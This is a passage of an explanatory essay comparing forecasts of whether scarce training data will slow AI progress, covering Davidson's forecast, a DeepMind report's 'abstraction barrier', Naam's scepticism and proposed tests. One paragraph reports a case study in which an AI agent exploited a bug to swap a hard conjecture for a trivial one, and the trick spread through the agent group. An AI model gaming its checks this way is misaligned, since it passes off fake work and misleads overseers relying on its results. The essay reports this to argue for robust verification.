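The scenario's proposer gives only about a 20% chance that it will seriously slow AI progress relative to forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's. Even if it does, the proposer expects faster research to eventually produce a more efficient kind of learner. The scenario therefore differs from Davidson's mainly in timing, and neither includes a permanent limit at human level.

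### New concepts and slow experiments

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin, Legg, Hutter and colleagues (2026) similarly call the shortage of text "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". If growing computing power drives progress, they expect it to produce more data too. A model can use extra computation to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the improved versions, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. Simulations and agents that act in the world can supply more data.

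Genewein and colleagues are less confident that this data will teach AI to form new concepts. They describe a possible "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from words and symbols, which people produced after extracting concepts such as force from their experience of the world. A model that only recombines these concepts might work faster and remember more than any person, yet be unable to form new ones. Of the obstacles in the report, this one comes closest to the ceiling argument, because it could hold each AI at about human level. They add that a large group of such systems might still surpass people.

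To illustrate the barrier, they imagine a model trained on as much text as current models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in that text. They think this model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics. That is plausible, but people also needed more than two centuries and many new instruments and experiments to get there. A fairer test would be whether the model could reach Newton's own results from the observations he had. This test would be hard to run, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model, and text generated by a later model might contain later ideas.

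If AI needs to form concepts from observations, it also has to test those concepts. In some fields, progress would depend on the speed of experiments, even with unlimited text and computing power.

Genewein and colleagues also worry about how to check work beyond human ability. In a case study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers had trained a new model on the accepted proofs, they would have taught it to cheat. Davidson's plan for constructing data of above-human quality needs checks that can withstand this kind of cheating.

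Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of an intelligence explosion for reasons that have little to do with training data. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He emphasises diminishing returns and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When he says that "we need better data", he means better measurements of AI progress. If he is right, solving the data shortage wouldn't be enough to cause an explosion, and Davidson's factor of two wouldn't apply. Naam still expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, so his view doesn't support the ceiling argument.

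### What each view predicts

The views differ most about fields where data is scarce and answers are hard to check. The table is partly inferred from these views, since their proponents don't all divide fields this way.

| View | Plentiful data | Cheap checks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's forecast | Mastery even with inefficient learning | Continued progress above human level | Slow at first, then rapid once AI research produces an efficient learner |
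| Every field needs its own data | Rapid progress once developers have gathered the data | The fastest progress, with limited benefit elsewhere | Slow progress until someone finds a better way to learn |
| The abstraction barrier, if it exists | Mastery of existing concepts | Superhuman speed within existing concepts | Progress at the speed of experiments |
| Naam's scepticism | Rapid progress, no explosion | Rapid progress, no explosion | Rapid progress by most standards, no explosion |

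Scores in mathematics and programming should rise under all of these views, so higher scores don't help us choose between them. Researchers could learn more by choosing a physical job that few people have recorded, such as operating an unusual machine, and counting the demonstrations a model needs to match a trained apprentice. Suppose people need 50 demonstrations and this year's model needs 50,000. If the next two generations need 5,000 and 500, models are probably approaching Davidson's efficient learner. If they still need about 50,000 while their mathematics scores keep rising, the field-by-field scenario is more likely.

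Companies' spending on expert data is a less direct sign. Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, according to Forethought. Rising revenue could mean that models still need a lot of data to learn a field, or that developers are teaching them more fields. The cost of bringing a model to the same standard in each new field would be more informative, and it should fall if models are learning to learn.

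The abstraction barrier would look doubtful if AI drew a useful new concept from raw measurements, and experiments then confirmed predictions that older concepts couldn't make. To test Naam's view, researchers could track whether each improvement in AI research makes the next one come sooner without a matching increase in computing power. Developers can test the paradigm tax when AI invents a major training technique. They could give the next model only the original description and see how well it uses the technique, then repeat the test with a large set of generated examples. The difference would show how much the lack of human explanations had limited the model.
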